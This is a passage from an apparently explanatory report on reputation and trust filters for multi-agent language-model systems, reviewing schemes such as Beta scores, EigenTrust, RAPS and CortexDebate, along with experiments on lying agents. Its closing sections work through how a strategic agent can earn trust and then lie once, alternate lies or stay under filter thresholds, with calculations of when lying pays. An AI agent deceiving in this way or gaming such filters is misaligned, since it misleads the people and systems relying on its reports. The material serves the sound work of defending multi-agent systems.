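good messages to the sender's record, and the same expression with s in place of the r on top gives the number of bad ones. If a reporter with forty good marks and no bad ones reports ten good messages, the receiver counts about 7.7 of them. If the reporter has only two good marks, the receiver counts 1.4, and if it is a newcomer, the receiver counts none. The method assumes that reports are independent, so the receiver must not count the same experience twice when it hears about it from two agents.

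EigenTrust takes this further by combining everyone's ratings into one global score per participant. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks. It works as follows:

1. Each participant subtracts its bad experiences with every other participant from its good ones, and replaces negative results with zero.
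2. It divides the results by their total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. This prevents a participant from giving its friends unlimited trust.
3. Everyone starts with some initial trust, and each participant passes its trust on to others in the proportions from step 2.
4. The system repeats step 3 until the amounts settle. In a simulated network of 1,000 participants, this took fewer than ten rounds.

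A rating therefore counts for more when it comes from somebody whom others trust. But a group whose members praise only each other could soak up trust and never pass it back. To prevent this, the designers choose a few pre-trusted participants and send them a fixed share a of all trust in every round. The full update is

tᵢ′ = (1 − a) Σⱼ cⱼᵢ tⱼ + a pᵢ

where tᵢ is the global trust in participant i, cⱼᵢ is the share of j's trust that goes to i, and pᵢ is i's share of the pre-trusted portion.

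Suppose agents A and B are honest, while X and Y are working together. A gives B 90% of its trust and gives X 10%, because X once sent it something useful. B trusts only A, and X and Y trust only each other. If a is 0, a little trust passes from A to X in every round and none comes back, so X and Y eventually hold all of it. If a is 0.2 and A is pre-trusted, X and Y end up with 19% of the trust. If the designers mistakenly pre-trust X instead, X and Y again end up with all of it.

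Kamvar and colleagues report that in simulations EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of participants colluded. They argue that participants who supply honest files are also likely to rate others honestly. But a strategic sender could do good work and lie only in its ratings. EigenTrust scores are also purely relative, so a receiver can use them to rank senders but not to judge whether the best one is good enough. Two participants with equal scores may both be excellent or both be mediocre, and a participant gives the same zero to a stranger as to somebody who has cheated it.

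RAPS has no global score. Each agent keeps its own estimates and bases them on what it has seen for itself. When agent *i* receives a message from agent *j*, the full scheme works like this:

1. A "watchdog", which is a language model working for *i*, checks the message and marks it as acceptable or as misbehaviour. Agent *i* adds the mark to its record of *j*.
2. Agent *i* can ask a few witnesses that have recently dealt with *j* for their own first-hand records.
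3. It compares each witness's estimate with its own. It divides the difference between the two by their combined uncertainty, and if the result reaches a set limit, it marks the report as incompatible and lowers its trust in the witness.
4. It admits a report if the report passes this test or if the witness has already earned its trust.
5. It multiplies the counts in each admitted report by a factor between 0 and 1, and adds them to its own.

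The comparison in step 3 protects an agent that already knows the sender much better than one that doesn't. Suppose a lying witness reports eight bad messages and one good one. If the receiver has seen eight good messages and one bad one from the same sender, the difference is about four times the combined uncertainty. If the receiver has no record of the sender, the difference is only about equal to the combined uncertainty. With a limit of 2, the first receiver would reject the report and the second would accept it, although the second needs more protection. The test also penalises an honest witness that is the first to notice a sender turning bad.

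Li and colleagues intend second-hand reports to adjust first-hand evidence without overwhelming it, but whether the reports stay within that limit depends on the factor in step 5. With λ at 0.9, a witness that has dealt with the sender for a long time holds about ten messages' worth of evidence. If the factor is 0.1, each such witness adds as much to the record as the receiver's own check, and three together would outweigh it.

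To test RAPS under attack, Li and colleagues told some of the agents to lie and ran the system on 153 general-knowledge questions. The table compares RAPS with a version that lacks the reputation scheme and with ordinary multi-agent debate.

| Liars | RAPS | RAPS without reputation | Multi-agent debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 agents | 88.2% | 86.9% | 85.0% |
| 1 of 5 | 87.6% | 83.7% | 78.4% |
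| 2 of 5 | 84.3% | 69.3% | 62.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 83.0% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| 5 of 10 | 86.3% | 53.6% | 47.7% |

The reputation scheme protects against constant liars, but these results give little evidence that the record itself matters. The version without reputation also lacks the watchdog, so the difference may come mostly from checking each message. The watchdog uses the same model as the agents, which scores 81.7% on these questions alone, so the watchdog can probably spot many wrong answers without using the sender's record. In the printed algorithm, records start afresh with each question, and the experiments allow at most five rounds per question, so an agent had little chance to build a long record before lying.

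### One score or one per skill

All of these scores treat a sender as equally reliable at everything. A filter could instead keep a separate score for each skill, such as reporting share prices or estimating revenue, but each score would then rest on less evidence. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, examine when separate scores are worthwhile and how much the score for one skill should draw on the others.

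Their estimate of agent *i*'s reliability at skill *k* is

R(i | k) = Σₘ Wₖₘ nᵢₘ oᵢₘ / Σₘ Wₖₘ nᵢₘ

where the sums run over all skills *m*, nᵢₘ is the number of times the system has checked agent *i* on skill *m*, and oᵢₘ is its average result there. The weight Wₖₘ sets how much evidence about skill *m* counts towards skill *k*, and a skill's weight for itself is always 1. If all the other weights are 0, each skill has an independent score. If they are all 1, the formula gives one overall average.

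Suppose the research agent got 38 of 40 share prices right but only one of two revenue figures. Its independent score for revenue is 0.5, and its overall average is 39/42, or 0.93. If share prices count towards the revenue score with a weight of 0.1, that score becomes (1 + 3.8) / (2 + 4), or 0.8. The revenue record is short, so it pulls the score only part of the way down from the overall average. If the agent later has 10 of 20 revenue figures right, the same weight gives 0.575, because the longer revenue record now outweighs the borrowed share-price record. With only two skills, borrowing always pulls a score towards the overall average. With more skills, Xia and Wang borrow only from related ones, so the score moves towards the agent's average on that group.

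Unlike the Beta score, the formula doesn't add two starting messages, so an agent whose record is a single success scores 1.0. Borrowing also lets a sender build trust on an easy skill and use it on a harder one.

Xia and Wang simulated 12 agents with four skills and measured how far the agent chosen for each skill fell short of the best one available. Borrowing evidence across skills helped most when agents differed a lot, skills were correlated, and there was little evidence about each skill. With one observation per agent and skill, the average shortfall was 0.107 with borrowing and 0.176 with independent scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. A weight of about 0.1 gave nearly all the benefit. One overall score did just as well when the agents were much alike, and independent scores did just as well when there was plenty of evidence for each skill. When skills were unrelated, borrowing with fixed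 weights made choices worse, so Xia and Wang also tested weights based on the correlations in the data.

They also propose a test that a designer can run on existing records. It compares three ways of assigning tasks: always using the best agent overall, using the best agent for each skill, and using the best agent for each task. Separate scores pass the test if choosing by skill improves the average result by at least 0.03, choosing by task improves it by at least 0.05, and different agents are best at different skills.

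In published results from 14 agents that used apps for payments, music and other everyday tasks, choosing agents by skill raised the average result from 0.743 to 0.784 and the success rate from 48.8% to 54.2%. On a harder set of tasks, the average result improved by only 0.010, so separate scores failed the test.

Even the larger gain may be partly due to chance. The test picks the best agent for each skill and then measures it on the same results, so it will tend to find an improvement even among equally good agents, especially when there are few results per skill. When Xia and Wang split the 168 tasks into three levels of difficulty, leaving about ten results per agent and skill, the gains rose to between 0.059 and 0.089. The harder set had about 48 results per agent and skill and the smallest gain. Xia and Wang attribute this pattern to differences in how strongly the skills are correlated,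 but chance would produce a similar one. A designer could check whether the gains are real by choosing the agents on one half of the records and measuring them on the other.

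## Acting on the score: blocking, weighting, labelling or showing the record

A filter can act on a score in five ways. It can drop messages from senders with low scores, weight each sender's vote by its score, cut the communication links between particular agents, write the score beside the message, or show the receiver the sender's record and leave the judgement to it. Ordinary code can enforce the first three regardless of how the receiving model responds, but a label or a record works only if the model uses it.

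### Blocking messages and weighting votes

Suppose three agents report whether a supplier's revenue rose or fell. One, with a score of 0.9, reports a fall. The other two, each with a score of 0.6, report a rise. A filter that blocks senders below 0.7 delivers only the report of a fall. A vote weighted by score gives the opposite answer, because the two reports of a rise have a combined weight of 1.2, against 0.9 for the fall.

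If the scores are accurate probabilities, the agents err independently, and a rise and a fall were equally likely beforehand, a fall is now four times as likely as a rise. The chance that the 0.9 agent is right and the other two are wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036.

To get this result from a vote, the system has to weight each agent's vote by the logarithm of its odds of being right, ln(p / (1 − p)). The 0.9 agent then has a weight of 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each. These weights rise steeply as scores approach 1, so one agent with a score of 0.95 outvotes seven agents with scores of 0.6. A strategic sender that has earned a score of 0.95 gets the same influence as an honest agent that deserves it.

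Blocking uses the scores more crudely than weighting does, since it treats a sender at 0.71 like one at 0.99. But in a debate, blocking prevents a message from persuading the receiver, which vote weights don't do. If an agent with a weight of 0.1 persuades two peers with weights of 0.9 each to adopt its wrong answer, that answer enters the vote with a total weight of 1.9, almost all of it from agents with good records. MiniRep could have this problem in a live debate because it adjusts weights only when it combines the answers.

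### Cutting links between agents

A system can limit persuasion by controlling which agents read each other's messages. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, propose a debate in which each agent reads only the peers that are likely to help it. Before each round, the system calculates a weight for the link from every sender to every receiver:

W = C × R × I / S

The formula comes from a management consultancy's measure of trust between people, and its four terms have new meanings here:

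- C, credibility, is an estimate of the sender's general ability, based on its model's size and the amount of training data.
- R, reliability, is the sender's average confidence in its own answers so far.
- I, intimacy, measures how much the sender's messages have differed from the receiver's. A larger difference raises the weight, on the theory that disagreement makes a debate more useful.
- S, self-orientation, is the number of exchanges with other agents that the sender has missed.

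Each receiver then reads messages only from senders whose links have at least the average weight. If its four incoming links have weights of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.3 and it reads two senders. Because the cut-off is relative, a receiver always reads at least one peer, even if all are poor. If all its peers are excellent, it still ignores at least one unless the weights are all equal.

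None of the four terms depends on whether the sender's past answers were right. A lying agent that sounds confident, contradicts the receiver and joins every exchange would do well on three of them. The system caps stated confidence at 0.8, which limits the benefit of overstating it but doesn't remove it. The fourth term, credibility, would do little to correct this among models of similar size, because the system calculates it from estimated loss. The models in the experiments have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and that difference changes the estimated loss by only about 0.015 out of nearly 2.

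The last term can also make exclusion permanent. With five agents, each can take part in up to eight exchanges over two rounds. If one agent has missed four and another has missed one, the first has a quarter of the second's weight, all else being equal, so it is likely to miss more. The printed formula divides by zero for any agent that has missed none, because its S is 0. This includes every agent in the first round, so working code must handle these cases differently.

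Sun and colleagues tested five open models on 100 questions from each of eight datasets, with no attackers. The table shows the average score across the datasets.

| Who reads whom | Average score |
|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 60.5% |
| Everyone reads everyone, with link weights | 63.8% |
| Fewer links, without link weights | 62.7% |
| Fewer links, chosen by the agents' own confidence | 62.1% |
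| Fewer links, chosen by peers' marks | 66.7% |
| Fewer links, chosen by the full formula | 69.4% |

On mathematics questions, all five models answered more accurately with CortexDebate than when every agent read every other agent's messages, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Some of the gain may come from shorter prompts, since CortexDebate reduced the text each agent had to read by up to 71%. These results suggest that honest agents can do well with fewer links, but they don't show that the formula would cut off a dishonest agent.

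A reputation filter could keep the same design and replace the formula with a score based on checked answers, much as Gou and Liu's DySCo uses trust to help choose links. But cutting a link stops only direct influence. If A stops reading C but still reads B, and B reads C, C's claim can reach A as B's opinion. CortexDebate also ends with an unweighted majority vote, so an agent's vote counts as much as any other even if nobody reads its messages.

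### How influence adds up during a discussion

To work out how much a sender's influence weight affects the outcome, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, use the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which comes from the social sciences and describes how people change their opinions in a group. In this version, an agent's belief is a set of probabilities, one for each possible answer. After each round, agent *i* updates its belief b by the rule

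bᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)

The rule mixes three beliefs:

- sᵢ is what the agent believed before it heard from anyone. The agent's stubbornness γᵢ is the share of the new belief that always comes from this starting point.
- bᵢ(t) is what the agent believes now. The agent's resistance to peers αᵢ sets how much of the remaining share comes from here.
- The sum is the average of its peers' current beliefs. The influence weight wᵢⱼ is the share of agent *i*'s attention to its peers that goes to agent *j*, so an agent's weights add up to 1.

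Suppose an agent has a stubbornness of 0.2 and a resistance of 0.5. It started out 90% sure that the supplier's revenue fell, and after some discussion it is 70% sure. Its peers' weighted average is 30%. Its new belief is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 58%.

Once a discussion settles down, only one combination of γ and α matters. This is the agent's peer susceptibility

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − α + γα)

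which is the share of its final belief that comes from its peers and not from its own starting point. In the example it is about 0.67. An agent with a stubbornness of 0.2 and no resistance has a susceptibility of 0.8.

Now suppose one agent is an attacker that never changes its mind, so its stubbornness is 1. Abedini and colleagues define the outcome as the average of all the agents' final beliefs, and the attacker's share of it as the weight that the attacker's starting belief has in that average. If everyone reads everyone, the share is

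r = 1/N + w(N − 1)ψ / (N(1 − ψ(1 − w)))

where N is the number of agents, ψ is the honest agents' susceptibility, and w is the influence weight that each honest agent gives the attacker. The 1/N is the attacker's own place in the average, and the rest is what it gains by influencing the others.

In a group of six agents, a receiver that gives its five peers equal attention assigns the attacker a weight w of 0.2. With a susceptibility of 0.8, the share is then 1/6 + 0.8/2.16, or about 0.54. The table compares this with the result of a filter that lowers or raises the weight. The last column assumes that honest agents initially gave the attacker's answer no chance of being right.

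| Attacker's influence weight | Attacker's share of the outcome | Honest agents' final belief in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, after the filter lowers it | 0.31 | 17% |
| 0.2, equal to everyone else's | 0.54 | 44% |
| 0.5, after the attacker earns trust | 0.72 | 67% |

One agent in six controls more than half of the outcome without any special reputation, because it never compromises and the others do. To hold its share below half, the filter has to keep its weight below

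(N − 2)(1 − ψ) / (Nψ)

which is about 0.167 here, slightly less than an equal weight. A filter that recognises the attacker can do much better than that. But if the attacker has built a good record, the filter makes the group worse off than it would be with no filter at all, since the attacker's share rises from 0.54 to 0.72.

How much trust amplifies an attacker's influence depends on how the system turns scores into weights. Suppose the attacker has a score of 0.95 and a receiver's four honest peers each have a score of 0.67. If weights are proportional to scores, the attacker's weight is 0.26 and its share of the outcome is 0.59. If weights are proportional to the logarithm of the odds, the attacker's weight is 0.51. Log-odds weighting makes the best use of accurate scores, but it also does the most damage when one of them is misleading.

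Making the honest agents harder to persuade also limits the attacker. With equal weights, lowering their susceptibility from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the attacker's share to 0.31, the same as cutting its weight to 0.05. This needs no scores, but it makes the agents slower to accept a peer's valid correction.

Influence weights have no effect on an attacker that coordinates the group. If every other agent reads only the coordinator, each must give it a weight of 1. The attacker's share is then 1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N, or 0.83 in the example. Abedini and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments without a filter. Averaged over six models and several kinds of instructions, attacks succeeded 65% of the time when the attacker was the coordinator, 33% when everyone read everyone, and 24% when the attacker could speak only to an honest coordinator.

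The researchers also asked agents to report their beliefs over ten rounds and fitted the model to those reports. The fit explained between 85% and 98% of the variation, depending on the language model and the task. When they fitted it only up to round 7 and predicted rounds 8 to 10, it still explained 77% to 97%. Later rounds are easier to predict than they might seem, because many discussions settle early. In one example, every honest agent had adopted the attacker's wrong answer by round 2, so a forecast of no further change would also have done well. The formula is a good guide to what makes an attacker stronger or weaker, but the exact shares depend on values of ψ and w that a designer can't set directly in a language model.

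### Writing the score beside the message

A designer can tell the receiving model how much to trust each sender. Abedini and colleagues put a label such as "TRUST_WEIGHT=0.650" next to the sender's name in the model's prompt. They also instruct the model to rank its peers by trust, add up the trust weights of the agents that gave each answer, and follow the most trusted agents even when the majority disagrees.

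How much influence a sender labelled 0.65 gets depends on how the receiver interprets the instructions, so the label doesn't act as a fixed weight. An instruction to let the highest-ranked agents dominate could give the top-ranked agent far more than a proportional share.

To calculate the labels, the system's owner marks some of the agents' answers against an answer key. It uses each agent's first answer, before the agent has read anyone else's, so an agent doesn't lose trust because a peer misled it. The experiments include three versions:

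- With a warm-up, the agents answer ten practice questions. An agent's trust is the square of the share it gets right, so eight correct answers earn 0.64 and five earn 0.25. The labels then stay frozen.
- With spot checks, everyone starts at 0.5. The owner checks a random 20% of the real questions and moves each agent's trust towards 1 after a right answer or towards 0 after a wrong one.
- The combined version starts with the warm-up scores and then updates them with spot checks.

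Spot checks work slowly because the update limits the effect of a single mistake. At the paper's settings, the score of an agent that is always wrong falls only from 0.5 to 0.46 after the first check and reaches 0 after seven. With one check every five questions, reaching 0 takes about 35 questions.

In the main test of the labels, one attacker defended a randomly chosen wrong answer to every question, regardless of the labels. There were 100 multiple-choice questions on common sense and 100 on choosing software tools. The table shows how often honest agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one. It includes only questions that the honest agents could all answer correctly without an attacker present. The figures are averages over the three arrangements of agents described above.

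| Model | No labels | Spot checks | Warm-up, then frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% |

The labels usually helped a great deal. Abedini and colleagues write that attacks became less successful on all the models, but with spot checks, attacks on MiniMax M2.5 became more successful. Ministral, the smallest model, had the smallest relative gain from the warm-up of any model except MiniMax, and it remained fairly easy to mislead.

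The labels seem to have worked even against an attacker that coordinated the group. Without labels, such an attacker misled GPT-5 mini agents 34% of the time on common-sense questions and 44% on tool choice. With warm-up labels, the average over all three arrangements was 2%, so the rate for the coordinator can't have been higher than about 8%. Influence weights alone can't explain this, because a receiver with only one peer has to give that peer all the weight it gives to peers. A low label can apparently make the receiver pay less attention to its peers overall, which the Friedkin-Johnsen model represents as lower susceptibility.

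This was an easy test for a reputation system, though. An attacker that gets every question wrong scores 0 in the warm-up, and almost any record would distinguish it from an honest agent. The frozen labels did best because they were accurate from the start and the attacker never changed. But an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly did more damage with frozen labels than with none. The measure counts only answers that the attacker spoiled, so it leaves out any harm the labels do among honest agents, such as when the highest-ranked one is wrong and persuades a majority that was right.

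### Do models use a record when they see one?

A single score doesn't show how the sender earned it. A receiver that can read the sender's record may notice that its past successes were all on questions about share prices, while the current question is about revenue. This helps only if the receiver uses the record, and *Epistemic Context Learning* found that small models often ignored it.

In the paper's first experiments, a receiver saw five earlier questions with two peers' answers to each, then a new question with the same peers' answers. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. The receivers were two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers.

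The researchers then changed the peers' behaviour on the new question. In one test, the peer with the perfect record was wrong and the other was right. In another, both were wrong. The table shows the receivers' accuracy and that of the same models trained to answer alone.

| Task and receiver | What peers sent | Alone | Records hold | Reliability reversed | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
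| Mathematics, Qwen | Answer | 64.9% | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Mathematics, Qwen | Answer and reasoning | 64.9% | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Mathematics, Llama | Answer | 37.8% | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.5% |
| Mathematics, Llama | Answer and reasoning | 37.8% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| Programming, Qwen | Answer | 63.5% | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| Programming, Qwen | Answer and reasoning | 63.5% | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
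| Programming, Llama | Answer | 43.2% | 59.5% | 51.4% | 5.4% |
| Programming, Llama | Answer and reasoning | 43.2% | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

After the reversal, accuracy fell by at most 11 percentage points and sometimes rose, whereas a receiver that relied on the record should have done much worse. The receivers had mainly learned to compare the current answers and pick the more convincing one.

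When both peers were wrong, the receivers did worse than they would have alone, often by a wide margin. Qwen solved 65% of the mathematics problems without help but only 5% after seeing two wrong answers. Training probably made this worse. One peer had been right on every training question, so the receivers could earn their reward by always choosing one of the two peers' answers.

### Teaching a model to use the record

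To make the receiver use the record, *Epistemic Context Learning* divides its work into two stages:

1. The receiver sees only the earlier questions and its peers' answers to them. It writes a short assessment of the peers, and in the main version it ends by naming the most trustworthy one.
2. The receiver sees its own assessment, the new question and the peers' new answers, but no longer sees the record. It then gives its final answer.

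During training, the receiver gets a reward of 1 for naming the reliable peer in stage 1 and nothing for naming anyone else. It gets a separate reward for a correct answer in stage 2. Separating the stages prevents the receiver from learning to guess the reliable peer from the current answers. A receiver that got both rewards but saw everything at once did learn to do this. When peers sent only their answers, its accuracy fell from 73.0% to 62.2% in mathematics and from 75.7% to 55.4% in programming.

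When peers sent only their answers, Qwen 2.5 3B with two stages and both rewards reached 81.1% in mathematics and 89.2% in programming. When peers also sent their reasoning, it reached 100% on both. The reward for naming the reliable peer produced most of the improvement, since two stages with only the final-answer reward reached 75.7% and 77.0% when peers sent only answers.

The researchers then tested a harder arrangement with four peers. One always argued for the correct answer, and the other three argued for wrong ones. All four ran on the same model, so writing style did little to show which one was right. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult exam questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers trained Qwen 3 4B and 8B to use the two stages and prompted larger models to follow them.

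On MMLU-Pro, the receivers named the reliable peer between 82% and 100% of the time. On the science questions, the larger models named it at least 85% of the time, but the two trained Qwen models did so only 40% to 53% of the time, where a random guess would score 25%. The difficulty of the questions matters because the record doesn't show which past answers were correct. In the example in the paper's appendix, it lists only each question and every peer's answer. The receiver has to mark the old answers itself, so it can judge its peers only on subjects it knows something about. It acts as its own judge model, and it marks the old answers with the same gaps in knowledge that it has on the new question.

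The experiments make up for this by using peers that are always right or always wrong. If the receiver knows the answer to even one of the five earlier questions, it can identify the reliable peer. Ordinary peers are much harder to tell apart. If one peer is right 80% of the time and another 60%, the better peer scores higher on five questions only about 64% of the time, even when the receiver has an answer key. They tie about 21% of the time, and the worse peer scores higher in the remaining cases.

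In a more natural version, the four peers were Gemini 3 Flash and three much weaker models, all trying to answer correctly. The benefit was less consistent. On the science questions, with answers only, the record raised the trained Qwen 3 4B's accuracy from 42.5% to 70.0%. But when Gemini 3 Flash was the receiver, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 85.0%, a difference of only three answers on the 40-question test. Its best peer was another copy of the same model, so the peer's answers could add little.

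### When a good record turns bad

A receiver that has learned to follow the record can be misled by it. The paper repeated the reversal test with receivers that used the two stages. The table gives their accuracy on 90 MMLU-Pro questions when they named the most trustworthy peer and then saw only the peers' answers. The first column of figures is for receivers that saw the current answers but no record.

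| Receiver | No record | Record holds | Reliability reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, trained | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B, trained | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

Every receiver did better with the record than without it while the peers behaved as before, and worse once the peers changed. The two trained models lost about 19 and 21 percentage points when reliability was reversed. In many of the earlier diagnostic tests the effect was near zero, which suggests that the two stages make receivers depend on the record. The comparison isn't a clean before-and-after one, however, because the earlier tests used different models, questions and numbers of peers.

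Gemini 3 Flash gained the most from a good record and lost the most from a misleading one. When it wrote a free-form assessment and didn't have to name the best peer, a misleading record cut its accuracy from 96.7% to 46.7%. GPT-5 mini gained little and lost less than Gemini did, perhaps because it checked the trusted peer's answer more carefully against its own knowledge.

*Epistemic Context Learning* takes these losses as confirmation that the method works, since only a receiver that uses the record can be harmed when the record is reversed. That is a fair reading, but the same figures also measure what a sender could achieve by earning trust and then abusing it. The paper acknowledges that a peer with a good record might later fail or come under an attacker's control.

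On these figures, showing the record improves Gemini 3 Flash's average accuracy as long as the record is misleading on fewer than about 43% of questions, or about 25% with free-form assessments. If peers err at random, most would probably stay well below both limits. But a strategic sender can choose which question to lie about, and a few more correct answers on routine questions may not make up for one false figure in a large payment.

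The paper also includes a test in which all four peers are wrong. On the science questions, Gemini 3 Flash answered 90% correctly on its own and 72.5% when it saw the wrong answers but no record. When it also saw the record and named a trustworthy peer from it, it got only 35%. The record therefore made the model more likely to abandon answers it could have worked out alone.

As a partial remedy, the researchers had the receiver work out its own answer separately and included that reasoning in the inputs to stage 2. The table shows accuracy on the science questions when every peer was wrong and sent only an answer.

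| Receiver | Alone | No record | Two stages | Two stages with own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 57.5% | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% | 72.5% | 35.0% | 55.0% |

Including each receiver's own answer helped it without lowering its accuracy when the reliable peer was right. But all three were still less accurate than when they answered alone, Gemini 3 Flash by 35 percentage points.

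## How a sender that earns trust first defeats the filter

A sender's record shows how it behaved while honesty suited it, and may contain no evidence of what it will do when it could gain by lying. Suppose the research agent has sent forty correct messages about prices and revenues, and now has to report the figure that will settle a large contract. An honest agent and a strategic sender waiting for the contract would both have sent those forty messages, so the receiver can't use the record to tell them apart. If one sender in ten is waiting for such a chance, about a tenth of the senders with this record will lie about the contract, although each has a Beta score of 0.976.

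### How many false messages a good record covers

A long record also reduces the effect of each bad mark. Suppose the research agent lies in every message after its forty good ones, and the system detects each lie at once. Its score after s lies is 41/(42 + s). After sixteen lies the score is still 0.707, so the filter accepts a seventeenth, which lowers the score to 0.695, below the threshold of 0.7.

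| Good messages before the first lie | Score before it | Score after it | False messages accepted in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.900 | 0.818 | 3 |
| 40 | 0.976 | 0.953 | 17 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.981 | 43 |
| 400 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 171 |

A sender that is right seven times in ten scores about 0.7, so it can send about three false messages for every seven good ones and still pass the filter. Late feedback lets more false messages through. If the marks arrive ten messages late, the filter accepts 27 false messages after forty good ones instead of 17. If they arrive only when the supplier publishes its accounts, the filter accepts every false figure sent before then.

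### When a lie pays

Suppose honesty earns the sender v for each message, for instance as a fee. The sender values what it will earn on the next message at d times what it earns on this one, the message after that at d², and so on. The factor d can stand for impatience, or for the chance that the sender will still be in use when the next message is due. A sender that stays honest can then expect

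v + dv + d²v + … = v / (1 − d)

If a lie brings in g and exposure ends all later earnings, lying is profitable when g is greater than v/(1 − d). When v is 1 and d is 0.95, the threshold is 20, so a sender should turn down a lie worth 15 fees but tell one worth 25.

This calculation flatters the filter, because it assumes that the system always catches the lie and always responds with permanent exclusion. If the system catches a lie with probability q, and a sender that escapes goes back to being honest, the lie pays when

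g > v(1 + qd / (1 − d))

With the same v and d, the limit falls to 10.5 when the system catches half of all lies and to 2.9 when it catches a tenth.

Under the plain Beta score, the certainty of being caught doesn't deter a sender from lying once. The research agent's first lie lowers its score from 0.976 to 0.953, and the filter still accepts its messages. If the agent is honest from then on, it loses no future earnings, so the lie is profitable whenever it brings in more than the fee for one honest message, rather than the fees for 20. The threat of exclusion starts to matter only once the sender has told almost as many lies as its record allows.

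The values of v and d depend on who controls the sender. An outsider who has taken over the research agent may collect none of its fees, in which case v is 0 and any gain makes a lie worthwhile. An operator who plans to retire the agent tomorrow has no later fees to lose, so d is 0 and the limit is a single fee. In both cases the agent still has the score it earned under different incentives.

The main danger is that some lies gain the sender much more than others. If every lie gained 5, a filter that could impose the limit of 20 would keep the sender honest throughout. But suppose lying gains the sender 2 on 99 messages in 100, and 50 on one in 100, chosen at random. The sender will be honest until a message offering 50 arrives, and then lie.

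The prospect of that lie also gives the sender a further reason to be honest in the meantime. Let W be the value of its whole plan just before it learns what the next message offers. If exposure ends all earnings, then

W = 0.99 × (1 + 0.95W) + 0.01 × 50

which gives a W of about 25. By lying now, the sender gives up its current fee and the rest of the plan, worth 1 + 0.95W together, so the limit rises from 20 to 24.8. A sender that is waiting for a big lie therefore has more to lose from a small one than a sender with no such plan, and its record on routine messages should look excellent.

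### One lie, a sustained switch or a steady mixture

A trusted sender can abuse its score in several ways, which leave different traces in its record. The table covers the sixty messages the research agent sends after its forty good ones, assuming the system marks each message correctly and immediately.

| What the sender does | False messages accepted | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Lies once and is otherwise honest | 1 | 0.980 |
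| Lies every time | 17 | 0.695, blocked after the 17th |
| Tells the truth and lies in turn | 30 | 0.696, blocked after the 60th message |
| Repeats seven true messages and three false ones | 18 | 0.814, still accepted |

A single lie is the hardest pattern to deal with. By the end of the sixty messages, the sender's score is slightly higher than it was before the lie. If the payment agent acted on the lie, it could do more damage than any other pattern, because the filter limits how often a sender can lie but not how much harm each lie does. The bad mark for the lie also looks the same as one for an honest mistake.

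A sustained switch is easier to catch, because the marks turn bad and stay bad. It can happen without a plan, since a faulty update to an honest agent's model would have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues also define an "adaptive" attack, in which several agents build reputations but only some of them deviate at a time, so the bad marks can be spread across several records.

Alternation, or the on-off attack, gets nearly twice as many lies accepted as constant lying does, because each true message restores some of the score that a false one removes. The sender in the last row of the table never lets its score fall below the threshold, so it can repeat its cycle of ten messages indefinitely.

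A-Trust's removal rule has a similar weakness, since a sender with 16 violations in every 20 messages never exceeds its 80% limit. A sender can stay within this fixed limit without looking honest, and it may know the limit from the system's documentation or guess it from what happened to other senders.

### Models of credibility from economics

Economists studied trusted informants who turn out to have other motives long before anyone scored software agents. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain and who can demonstrate reliability only through actions. The sender benefits from building a reputation by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting that reputation. A hostile sender therefore has a reason to begin by behaving exactly as a friendly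 one would.

The sender in this model knows the truth precisely, so a receiver who later learns the truth can recognise a false message as a lie, much as in the case above where exposure is certain. Language-model agents often make honest mistakes, so the assumption of precise knowledge fits them poorly.

Sobel's result also depends on the information being valuable. A hostile sender that gives the receiver valuable information helps the party it means to harm. Under a plain Beta score, the sender can earn trust while helping much less, since a correct figure for the cost of office paper earns the same mark as a correct figure for a large contract. However, Sobel presents the theory as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts, and the receiver benefits from every accurate message before the betrayal. The research agent's forty good figures were useful even if it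 sent them in order to be believed later.

*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to senders whose information is noisy. These senders have privileged information about an asset and can profit by making misleading announcements about it. Since honest announcements sometimes turn out wrong, the public can't be sure whether a bad forecast was a lie or a mistake. Opportunists can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

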